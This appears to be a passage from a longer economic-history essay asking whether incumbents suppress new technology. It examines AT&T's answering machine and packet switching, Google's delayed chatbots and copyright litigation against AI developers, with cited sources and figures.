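For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. It controlled the regional Bell telephone companies, owned their equipment maker, Western Electric, and shared ownership with Western Electric of Bell Laboratories, one of the world's leading industrial research centres. Federal and state commissions supervised AT&T's prices and conditions, and nobody competed with it for long-distance calls. The replacement effect applies fully to a company this well protected, because no rival is about to take the profits that an invention might reduce. AT&T rejected at least two important technologies: its own answering machine in the 1930s, and packet switching, the method of sending data that the internet uses, in the 1960s.

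### The rule against attachments

From the early 1910s, AT&T's tariffs, the schedules of prices and conditions it filed with its regulator, barred customers from attaching anything to the network that the telephone company had not supplied or approved. The company could remove an offending device or cut off the customer's service. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, AT&T applied the ban even to plastic covers on the directories in public telephone booths.

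AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole system and so had to control every part of it. This argument had some merit, because a badly made device could hold a line open and block other calls. But the ban covered harmless devices too, and an outside inventor needed permission from the company whose business the invention might disrupt.

### Hickman's answering machine

The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen showed the first answering machine in Paris in 1900. It used a magnet to record sound on a wire. Bell Laboratories began funding research on magnetic recording in 1930, and one of its engineers, Clarence Hickman, built a working answering machine. For six months in 1934, callers to the laboratory heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

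AT&T did not sell the machine. The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the Bell archives, along with memoranda giving management's reasons, and published the story in 1993. Management believed that recording would drive people away from the telephone. In 1930 an executive wrote that if callers thought such a device might be connected at either end, "it would greatly restrict the use of the telephone".

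In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the law professor Tim Wu describes two fears from Clark's memoranda. Businessmen might worry that somebody would use a recorded conversation to undo a written contract. People might also stop using the telephone for obscene, indecent or ethically dubious conversations, which one estimate put at about two-thirds of all calls. Clark also found a broader motive. Managers thought good service depended on controlling everything attached to the network, so they distrusted any invention that might affect it.

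AT&T also had a more ordinary commercial alternative. According to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*, from 1936 the company let small businesses forward their calls to answering services with live operators, and it leased switchboards to those services. But the reasons given in the memoranda were about losing calls.

Those fears turned out to be wrong, since people kept using the telephone after recorders became common. Goertzel assumes that corporations will foresee a threat to their owners, but AT&T suppressed a product because of a danger that did not exist. A company's forecast therefore need not be accurate to cause a delay, and the company may resist the wrong technology.

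Some accounts exaggerate the secrecy, since Hickman described his recording method in the Bell System's own technical journal in 1937, where any engineer could read about it. Earlier recorders had to run their wire or tape very fast, which limited their commercial use. *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape*, Hickman's paper, explains how he got good sound at only 16 inches per second by magnetising a steel tape in a different direction. Wu nevertheless says that AT&T concealed the research so well that it came to light only in the 1990s, and Clark, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, writes that upper management hid the laboratory's successes. AT&T did hold back the product, and it could stop anyone else from attaching one to a telephone.

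### How rival machines got through

Magnetic recording reached American consumers by other routes. During the Second World War, the American government paid the Armour Research Foundation and the Brush Development Company to supply recorders to the military, and German tape technology arrived after the war. The United States may have lost about ten years, but AT&T was hardly the only cause. Clark says AT&T actively discouraged others from developing magnetic recording, but its tariffs applied only to equipment used with a telephone.

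Tariffs were an obstacle for answering machines. By 1950 Mohawk Business Machines of New York was selling the Tele-Magnet, which sat under a telephone, sensed the ring, lifted the receiver with a mechanical arm and recorded the message on wire. Its Californian distributor had sold 38 in the state when it complained that the local Bell company was threatening to cut off customers who used one. The California Public Utilities Commission dismissed the complaint in *Doehart Corporation vs. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1951). An AT&T engineer who had tested several machines for most of 1950 testified that the wire sometimes broke and that many messages from other exchanges were hard to understand. Three users said the machine was reliable, but it failed to rewind properly when the distributor demonstrated it at the hearing.

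The faults were probably real, but the commission took its expert evidence from the side that wanted the ban and declined to rule on whether the ban was reasonable. According to Smithsonian magazine, AT&T began offering its customers an answering machine at about the same time, 17 years after Hickman's trial.

Mohawk and another manufacturer had also complained in 1949 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service between states. The FCC took almost five years to reach a final decision. It concluded that people would use answering machines mainly for local calls and left the matter to state and local regulators, according to its *Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1954). A manufacturer might therefore have to win the same argument state by state.

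Disputes over two other devices ended the ban. The first concerned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. Its maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, and seven years later the FCC sided with AT&T. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1956, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them without harming the public. AT&T rewrote its tariff but kept a general ban on connecting outside equipment.

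The second was the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone to a two-way radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, had sold about 3,500 of them by 1966, although the telephone companies told customers that the device was prohibited. Carter brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the tariff question to the FCC. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson wrote the FCC's June 1968 decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson 1968). The FCC ruled that the ban had been unlawful from the start because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. It struck down the ban for all such equipment but let telephone companies set reasonable technical standards.

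AT&T used that allowance to keep some control. The FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969) lists the Justice Department among those who asked the FCC to reconsider its order on the replacement tariffs. AT&T was still insisting in 1974 that a battery-powered answering machine needed a special connecting device, according to *History of Computer Communications*.

Wu points out that answering machines did not sell widely until the 1980s, almost 50 years after Hickman built his. AT&T was not responsible for the whole delay. Wu says the machines were also slow to sell in most of the world, which AT&T did not serve, though many countries had telephone monopolies of their own. Early machines were also bulky; the Tele-Magnet was more than two feet long.

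### Baran's network

In 1959 Paul Baran joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wanted to design a communications network that could survive a nuclear attack, so that neither superpower would feel pressed to fire first. The telephone network could not survive one, because it depended on a hierarchy of switching centres. RAND calculated that an attack on American strategic forces would disable the telephone network even if it was not a target.

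A telephone call at that time held one continuous path open between two people. In packet switching, a computer cuts a message into small blocks, labels each with its destination and sends them separately. Each switching point keeps a copy of a block until the next point confirms that the block has arrived. If no confirmation comes, it sends the copy by another route. The receiving computer puts the blocks back in order.

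Baran's simulations showed that such a network needed only about three times the minimum number of links to survive the loss of half or more of its switching points. The signals had to be digital, because a switching point can restore a digital signal exactly before passing it on. AT&T's analogue signals lost quality at every link and became unusable after about five.

Baran described the approach in a RAND paper in 1960 and then in *On Distributed Communications*, eleven reports that RAND released in 1964. He included much of the detail to answer objections. When people doubted that the blocks would reach their destinations, RAND ran simulations, and when they said the computers would cost too much, Baran designed one on paper. Living Internet's *Paul Baran Invents Packet Switching* quotes a plan to spend $23.7 million on development and to let the Air Force review the work and change course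 at several points.

Baran told Wired in 2001 that the Air Force wanted AT&T to build the network and offered to pay for it, but that AT&T refused. In *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill, 1990), he recalled Jack Osterman of AT&T saying that the network could not possibly work, and that even if it could, AT&T was not going to allow the "creation of a competitor to ourselves".

Baran gave other reasons. Everything AT&T added had to work with its existing equipment, so the company replaced parts one at a time and never considered a new overall design. Its senior engineers had spent their careers on analogue systems. Digital specialists at Bell Laboratories understood the proposal and liked it, but headquarters considered these specialists impractical. The laboratory's executive director, Ed David, invited Baran and AT&T's chief engineer to his house and explained each man's points to the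 other.

Most of this comes from Baran, who was speaking decades later about a company that had turned him down. His memory was not perfect. He told O'Neill that the telephone company had sued Hush-A-Phone in every state, when Hush-A-Phone had brought the complaint. In his account, Osterman apparently objected to the competition but also thought the network would fail, so this was not simple suppression. A company can delay a technology because it doubts the technology will work, even if it doesn't see it as a threat.

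AT&T's refusal did not end the project either. In 1965 RAND advised the Air Force to build the network without AT&T, and a review committee agreed that it would work. The Defense Department then gave the job to its Defense Communications Agency, which Baran thought knew too little about digital technology. Baran and Frank Eldridge, a friend who worked on communications funding at the Pentagon, stopped the project themselves in 1966 because they feared that a botched attempt would discredit the idea for years.

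By then, the British researcher Donald Davies had independently arrived at the same idea and called the blocks "packets". The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency used packet switching in the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and gave the engineering firm BBN the contract for it. The ARPANET began operating in 1969. KUNC's *Architect of the Internet Paul Baran Dies at 84* (2011), citing the New York Times, says that AT&T repeatedly refused to work with Baran or the ARPANET. The refusal could not stop the project, because the government was paying for it and had found another contractor.

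### The 1956 patent settlement

In January 1949, the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit to open AT&T's markets by separating the company from Western Electric. The Defense Department, which depended on AT&T for military work, lobbied on its behalf. AT&T and the Justice Department settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of businesses other than regulated communications. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

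*History of Computer Communications* questions whether the licensing terms changed much, because AT&T already licensed its patents fairly freely and had spread transistor technology. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that compulsory licensing raised follow-on innovation by 17%, mostly because of young and small companies. They compared later inventions that built on Bell patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners, which the decree did not cover. Any gap that opened after the decree shows its effect if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same course.

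In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues describe the increase as lasting but find it only outside telecommunications, probably because AT&T had other ways to keep competitors out of that industry. A free patent was little help to a company that could not attach its product to the network or sell it to the Bell companies, which Western Electric supplied. In other industries, the patents themselves had been a larger part of the obstacle. The 17% increase applies only to inventions that built on Bell's patents, not to American innovation as a whole.

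### How far the case carries over to AI

| | Answering machine | Packet switching |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Fear that recording would discourage calls, and a wish to control the whole network | Disbelief, commitment to the existing system and reluctance to create a competitor |
| Means | Shelving its own machine and banning attachments | Refusing to build the network while holding the long-distance monopoly |
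| Length of delay | 17 years before AT&T offered a machine (1934–1951), and 34 before the FCC struck down the ban (1934–1968) | About four years because of AT&T (1961–1965), out of about eight before the ARPANET (1961–1969) |
| What ended it | Wartime government funding, German technology, rival manufacturers, a court and the FCC | RAND's advice to proceed without AT&T, then government money for the ARPANET |

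The answering machine is nearly ideal evidence for Goertzel's argument. AT&T withheld a product it could have sold, to protect its main business, and obstructed rivals for decades. Competition alone did not end the obstruction, contrary to what Goertzel's critics would expect, because AT&T could keep competitors' machines off the network. But AT&T could enforce its rules only while regulators accepted them. The FCC and the California commission both turned manufacturers away, and AT&T's control weakened once a court and then the FCC changed course.

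AI developers have no legal monopoly, and no single network lies between them and their customers, who can switch to a rival without anyone's permission. The AT&T case would apply more fully only if one company controlled something that every AI system must connect to, or if a government reserved the business for approved firms. Wu, writing about internet companies, thought the steady supply of start-ups made lengthy suppression hard to imagine, but that the largest platforms might have more reason to discourage or absorb certain inventions as they grew.

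The two episodes also differ in how much the state wanted the technology. AT&T obstructed answering machines for decades, and few officials had a reason to care. The armed forces wanted a network that could survive a war, and the Air Force was ready to go around AT&T within about four years. Governments want AI for military and economic reasons, so a company that tried to hold AI back would probably face the kind of pressure AT&T faced over packet switching.

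## Google's unreleased chatbots, 2020 to 2026

In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots. Google then built its own chatbots and kept them from the public. In November 2022 a much smaller company, OpenAI, released ChatGPT. Google had more to lose from chatbots than almost anyone, because it earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results. Goertzel would expect such a company to withhold its chatbots, a decision his critics would expect it to regret.

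A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. A transformer makes this prediction by calculating how much each token in a passage matters to the others. During training, it can process all the tokens in a passage at once instead of one after another, which makes it practical to train very large models on huge amounts of text. Modern language models are based on this design, as the federal judge Amit Mehta found in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), an antitrust case about Google's search engine.

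### Meena and LaMDA

The fullest account of the unreleased chatbots is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It relies heavily on unnamed insiders but names some of its sources.

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, began a chatbot called Meena as a side project in about 2018. Outsiders first learned of it from a 2020 paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, which compares Meena's replies with those of older chatbots. In one sample, somebody tells a friend that he doesn't have the voice for his usual karaoke song, and the friend calls this harsh. Meena responds that it was an observation, not a criticism, while a rival program, Cleverbot, only repeats a name from the conversation.

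Meena's developers wanted to give outsiders at least limited access to it. OpenAI had recently given researchers a version of a similar model, GPT-2, while it worried about what the public might do with the full model. Google's leaders refused. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, then joined the project, and the team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demonstration.

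In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet, presented two recorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, but the public could not use the chatbot. When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave Google, Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbots to the public in 2022.

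Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, told the Journal that the company came close to a release in May 2022. He said Google dropped the plan after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused a controversy inside the company.

### ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December Google's executives issued a "Code Red" telling staff to focus on AI, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a 2023 Washington Post report. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that drew partly on the LaMDA work. The next day, Microsoft was due to show its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology.

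The Post reported that Google lowered its standards for Bard, and Google said it wanted testers to have the chatbot even if it wasn't perfect. An answer Google used to promote Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on 8 February Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8%, a loss of about $100 billion. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* called the rushed debut a significant blow to Google's reputation.

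The executives who had held LaMDA back had feared this kind of embarrassment, so they had some reason to feel vindicated. Microsoft's preview also contained errors, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations after users reported disturbing replies. But investors may have been reacting as much to the possibility that Google had fallen behind as to a mistake about a telescope.

### What Google was afraid of

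The evidence for Google's motives varies a good deal in quality.

| Motive | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Safety and fairness | A former product manager, speaking under his own name, on the refusal to release Meena |
| Accuracy | Company statements, mostly made after ChatGPT |
| Reputation | Current and former employees, including Shazeer |
| Damage to the search business from a bad public demonstration | Unnamed people who knew the company |
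| Chatbots replacing searches that carry advertisements | Inference by journalists and analysts |

The product manager was Gaurav Nemade, who worked on the chatbot until 2020. Fox Business quotes him as saying that Google's leaders rejected a limited release because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted those principles in 2018 after its employees protested against military work. A spokesman was vaguer, saying that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. He also said there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product people can safely use every day.

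Google also had an example to avoid. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler.

The commercial motive closest to Goertzel's argument, a fear that people would stop searching, has the least support. People who knew the company told the Journal that executives worried public demonstrations could harm Google's reputation and its search advertising, but that is a fear of scandal. The idea that chatbots could replace search appeared in articles such as Fortune (2023), which observed that chatbots suited Microsoft, a seller of workplace software, better than a company that depended on advertisements. The same article quoted an analyst who thought ChatGPT was too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to run to seriously threaten Google's search business.

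The court record offers little support for the inference that Google held back its chatbots to protect search. Mehta later noted that no witness at the first trial in the search case, in the autumn of 2023, testified that generative AI threatened search engines in the near term. Google was defending itself against a charge of monopoly, so if its executives had feared chatbots since 2020, they had good reason to present them as a new rival. On the other hand, De Freitas and Shazeer had told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise search, so the idea was known within the company.

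Google's concern for safety may be impossible to separate from its concern for profit here. Shazeer has said that large companies weigh the risk of launching something that can say anything against the potential gain. A start-up with no customers risks very little, whereas Google risked the trust behind a business that brought in most of Alphabet's $283 billion of revenue in 2022. This is the replacement effect operating through reputation, and it would have made Google more cautious than OpenAI even if both had cared equally about safety.

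### How much time the public lost

Google took about three years to release a chatbot to the public, from the Meena paper in January 2020 to Bard in March 2023. The public waited less time because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If LaMDA could have gone on sale when Pichai demonstrated it in May 2021, Google's caution delayed public access by 18 months. If the release that Lemoine described in May 2022 was the earliest realistic date, the delay was six months. Counting from the Meena paper gives almost three years, but that treats an early prototype as a finished product.

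Google's delay in releasing a chatbot hurt its research less than its product. It published *LaMDA* (2022) more than a year before the public could use Bard. *LaMDA* cites OpenAI's work on language models and on how they improve with scale, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on Google's transformer architecture. The companies were learning from each other's papers while only OpenAI was willing to release a chatbot to the public.

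Google's delay could still have slowed AI research indirectly. ChatGPT's popularity drew heavy investment into AI, and a popular chatbot from Google might have drawn it sooner. The research that money funded would then have happened earlier, by at most the length of the delay.

Competition led Google to release its chatbot, but it also made the company less willing to share its research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, announcing limits on what researchers could publish. A former researcher said that a paper on language models could now require repeated, intense reviews by senior staff. The restrictions drove another group of researchers to leave.

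### The search case

Google could hold back other companies as well as itself. In October 2020 the Justice Department sued it for monopolising online search (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*). In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had broken the law by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. The agreements covered about half of American searches. They left rivals without enough user data to improve and discouraged other companies from investing in search.

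These contracts did not keep ChatGPT out, because Google could not stop people from opening a chatbot in a browser. AT&T had more control over its telephone network and could cut off a customer who attached an answering machine. By September 2025, when Mehta ruled on remedies, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they would once have searched for. An Apple executive had testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots.

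Mehta wrote that generative AI "changed the course of this case". He described the generative AI market as highly competitive, with many new entrants and plenty of capital, and he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to that market. He therefore banned exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini chatbot as well as for its search engine. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for placement.

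More than a year later, the ruling has changed little. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by May Google still did not have to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms or decided which companies qualified. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that Google wants the appeals court to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from the data even if the rest of the ruling stands. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 October, Mehta worried that the preparations were still dragging on. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

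*Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) argues that the ban on exclusive contracts is unlikely to accomplish much, because Google can still pay to be the default for both search and AI, and Mehta accepted that nobody could outbid it. Soon after the final judgment, Apple agreed to a multibillion-dollar deal to use Gemini in Siri. Google failed to keep chatbots off the market, but it may still be able to keep competing chatbots from gaining many users if people come to use whichever assistant is already on their phone.

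### Catching up

Two years after Bard's launch, Google was still far behind OpenAI. Google estimated that in March 2025 the Gemini app received about 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion, figures that Mehta cites. The number of people using Gemini then grew quickly.

| Date | Gemini app's monthly users |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 350 million |
| July 2025 | 450 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million |
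| July 2026 | 950 million |
| October 2026 | 1 billion |

The 2025 figures are from Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025), which notes that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by that October. ChatGPT's weekly count leaves out people who use it only once or twice a month, so the gap was wider than the two numbers suggest. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reported the billionth user.

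Google has caught up in quality. At its launch on 28 October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026) says that Google initially gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity specialists and set no date for a general release. This is very different from how Google treated LaMDA, because it had released another new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a wider market two weeks earlier.

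In 2024 Google paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion, officially to license its technology, though OODA Loop reports that people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who helped arrange it, said the company had been too timid about releasing AI, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Shazeer stayed for less than two years before leaving again in 2026, this time for OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*.

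Dean left that August with at least three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that plans to automate machine-learning research and use the results to improve its own technology, which would be recursive self-improvement. Google invested in the start-up and agreed to supply its computing, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). A corporation trying to prevent a Singularity would presumably try to stop such a project.

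### What happened to search revenue

If Google's executives feared that chatbots would ruin search advertising, they have so far been as wrong as AT&T's managers were about recording.

| Third quarter | Google's search revenue | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $44.0 billion | 11% |
| 2024 | $49.4 billion | 12% |
| 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | $63.4 billion | 12% |

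The figures are from Anue鉅亨's *Alphabet單日市值蒸發1666億美元 美股史上第五慘* for 2023, and from Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* for 2024 and 2025 and *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* for 2026. Revenue rose 44% in three years, during which Google put AI-written answers above its search results and added a chatbot-like tab called AI Mode.

The yearly figures don't show that growth slowed during 2026, from 19% in the first quarter to 17% and then 12%. In October Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors that AI Mode was one of the causes, because its queries were multiplying and earned less than ordinary searches. People often use AI Mode early in their research, before they are ready to buy, so advertisers have less reason to pay. The next day Alphabet lost more than $500 billion in market value, its largest loss ever, according to Bloomberg's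 *Alphabet loses over $500 billion in market value*. Heavy spending on data centres also alarmed investors.

Schindler said currency movements were the largest cause of the slowdown since the previous quarter, and also cited a European trade rule and the end of the football World Cup. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (2026) argues that these causes are temporary, while the effect of AI Mode will grow with every query until its advertisements earn more. Its author, who sells measurements of how companies appear in AI answers, discloses this interest. The argument is sound, but Google does not publish AI Mode's revenue, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the effect is.

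Google is expanding AI Mode anyway. Pichai compared this to the move to mobile phones, when the company improved the product first and worked out how to make money from it later. BOL News' *Google loses $500 billion in market value* reports that Kim Scott, a former Google advertising executive, said the company would rather disrupt its own business than let a competitor do it. This does not contradict Goertzel's narrower claim, since Google plainly expects AI to make it more money eventually.

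### The four questions

| | Google's chatbots |
|---|---|
| Motive | Safety standards and fear for its reputation; protection of search advertising is mostly an inference |
| Means | Withholding its own product; its contracts for default placement did not keep chatbots out |
| Length of delay | About three years for Google (2020–2023), and probably 6 to 18 months for the public |
| What ended it | ChatGPT |

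Goertzel's critics would have predicted something close to this. Google was reluctant to release its chatbots and lost two of its best researchers. A smaller rival got to market first, and Google then rushed out a product it had considered unready. It had acted as if no rival was coming, and it changed course within weeks of finding that it had one, without a court or regulator having to intervene.

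But OpenAI had Google's research to work from. If Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, OpenAI would have needed to discover something like it independently or hire people who knew about it, and the delay might have been much longer. A company that makes an equally important discovery now is less likely to publish it. Its researchers can still resign, as De Freitas and Shazeer did, and take their knowledge with them, which may be harder to prevent than publication.

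## Copyright owners and online platforms against AI developers

Publishers, record companies and film studios own much of the material that AI developers use for training, and online shops and forums run websites that AI products access. Many of these companies could lose business to AI. A copyright owner can ask a court to restrain another company's chatbot, whereas Google could do little against chatbots except withhold its own.

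### How copyright could stop a model

Copyright gives the owner of a book, song or article the exclusive right to copy it. A developer has to copy a work to train a model on it, so training is illegal unless the developer has permission or a legal defence. The main American defence is fair use, which lets people copy for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. For the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new instead of serving the same purpose as the original.

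If the defence fails, the owner can ask for an injunction, an order to stop the infringement. The owner can also claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work without proving any loss, according to City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*. A court can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model itself if a judge decided that it contained copies of the works. *Complaint* (2026), a suit filed against Anthropic in May, alleges that Claude's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, contain near-verbatim copies of copyrighted works.

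The New York Times asked for all three remedies when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It wanted the court to order the destruction of every GPT model that incorporated its articles. If a judge had quickly agreed, ChatGPT would have gone offline about a year after its launch.

### The California rulings and the Anthropic settlement

The first major rulings on large language models came from two federal judges in San Francisco in June 2025. One of them, Judge William Alsup, held in a case brought by three authors against Anthropic that training Claude on their books was fair use, comparing it to a person reading books and later writing something new, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026). He also rejected the argument that training would unfairly produce a flood of competing works, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*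 explains.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against another group of authors, but on the much narrower ground that they had offered no good evidence that Meta's model hurt their sales. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model could flood the market with competing works. A better-prepared plaintiff might therefore win before Chhabria with this argument, which Alsup had rejected.

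However, Alsup held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to keep a "central library" of pirated books. The company had downloaded more than 7 million books from pirate websites and kept them whether or not it planned to train on them. A trial on damages was due to begin in December 2025, but Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion. Another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

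Anthropic's copyright settlement covers more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). A court filing quoted in IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025) compares the payment of about $3,000 per book with the legal minimums. Multiplying each rate by the number of books gives the total amounts at stake.

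| Rate | Per book | Total for 482,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum | $150,000 | $72 billion |

The settlement was about 1% of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised by June 2026 (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026). It was a larger share of what Anthropic had raised when it agreed to settle, because much of that money came later. The maximum damages could have destroyed the company in 2025.

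Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, and the deal covers only past conduct, according to Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History*. But it did not have to delete or change its models, a lawyer told States Newsroom in *Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement could set precedent*. Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them for training. Alsup held that this was fair use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026).

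Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can train on a book by buying one copy. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, law professor Deven Desai put the average price of a book at about $20 and said Anthropic should have just bought the books. At that price, 7 million books would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. A rule like this makes training slightly more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

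### A start-up that did not survive

A copyright suit has already helped to close one AI company. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court judgments, which anyone may copy. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memoranda using headnotes, which are summaries from Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw. ROSS had asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, and ROSS shut down in January 2021, saying that the suit had left it unable to raise money.

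The case continued after ROSS closed, and on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS's copying was not fair use. Only the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, favoured ROSS, because headnotes are mostly factual. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* reports that the court considered the use "minimally transformative, at best", since ROSS's product did the same job as Westlaw. The copying also harmed a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

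That last finding could matter to other developers, because each licence a developer buys is evidence that a market for training data exists, which helps other owners argue that unlicensed training harms that market. But the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, and distinguished ROSS's product from AI that generates new text. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* concludes that the main question about generative AI is still open.

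This is the closest parallel to AT&T and the answering machine. An incumbent used a legal right to stop a rival product that threatened its main business, and the rival was gone years before an appeals court decided who was right. But Thomson Reuters did not want to keep AI out of legal research, since in 2023 it paid $650 million for Casetext, a start-up that sold an AI assistant to lawyers. Peter A's prediction that owners would try to control a technology fits this case better than Goertzel's prediction that they would try to prevent it.

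### Suing and licensing at the same time

Most owners have been more willing to license their work than Thomson Reuters was. In May 2024 News Corp, which publishes The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. The New York Times negotiated with OpenAI before suing it, and in 2025 licensed its articles to Amazon. *Bloomberg Law* says that OpenAI and others made such deals partly to avoid lawsuits.

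Universal and Warner went from suing AI music developers to making licensing deals with them within 18 months. In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose models generate songs, for up to $150,000 per recording. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Udio agreed to pay compensation and build a new service trained on licensed music, and it stopped letting users download their songs. A month later Warner settled with Suno, which promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. These settlements restricted working models more than any of the rulings in the cases against Anthropic, Meta and ROSS did, but they let the start-ups stay in business and gave the record companies a share of the revenue.

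Disney and the parent company of Universal Pictures sued the image-generator developer Midjourney in June 2025. That December, Disney announced plans to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 Disney characters to the company for three years.

These deals suggest that most copyright owners wanted to be paid, and that they demanded the destruction of models mainly to raise the price. A company that wanted to stop AI would not sell training data to the largest developers. Lawyers also routinely ask for every remedy the law allows, so the demand is weak evidence of what a client wants. Some individual authors may sincerely want the models destroyed, but the Los Angeles Times describes the roughly 350 authors who opted out of the Anthropic settlement as betting on larger payments from their own suits.

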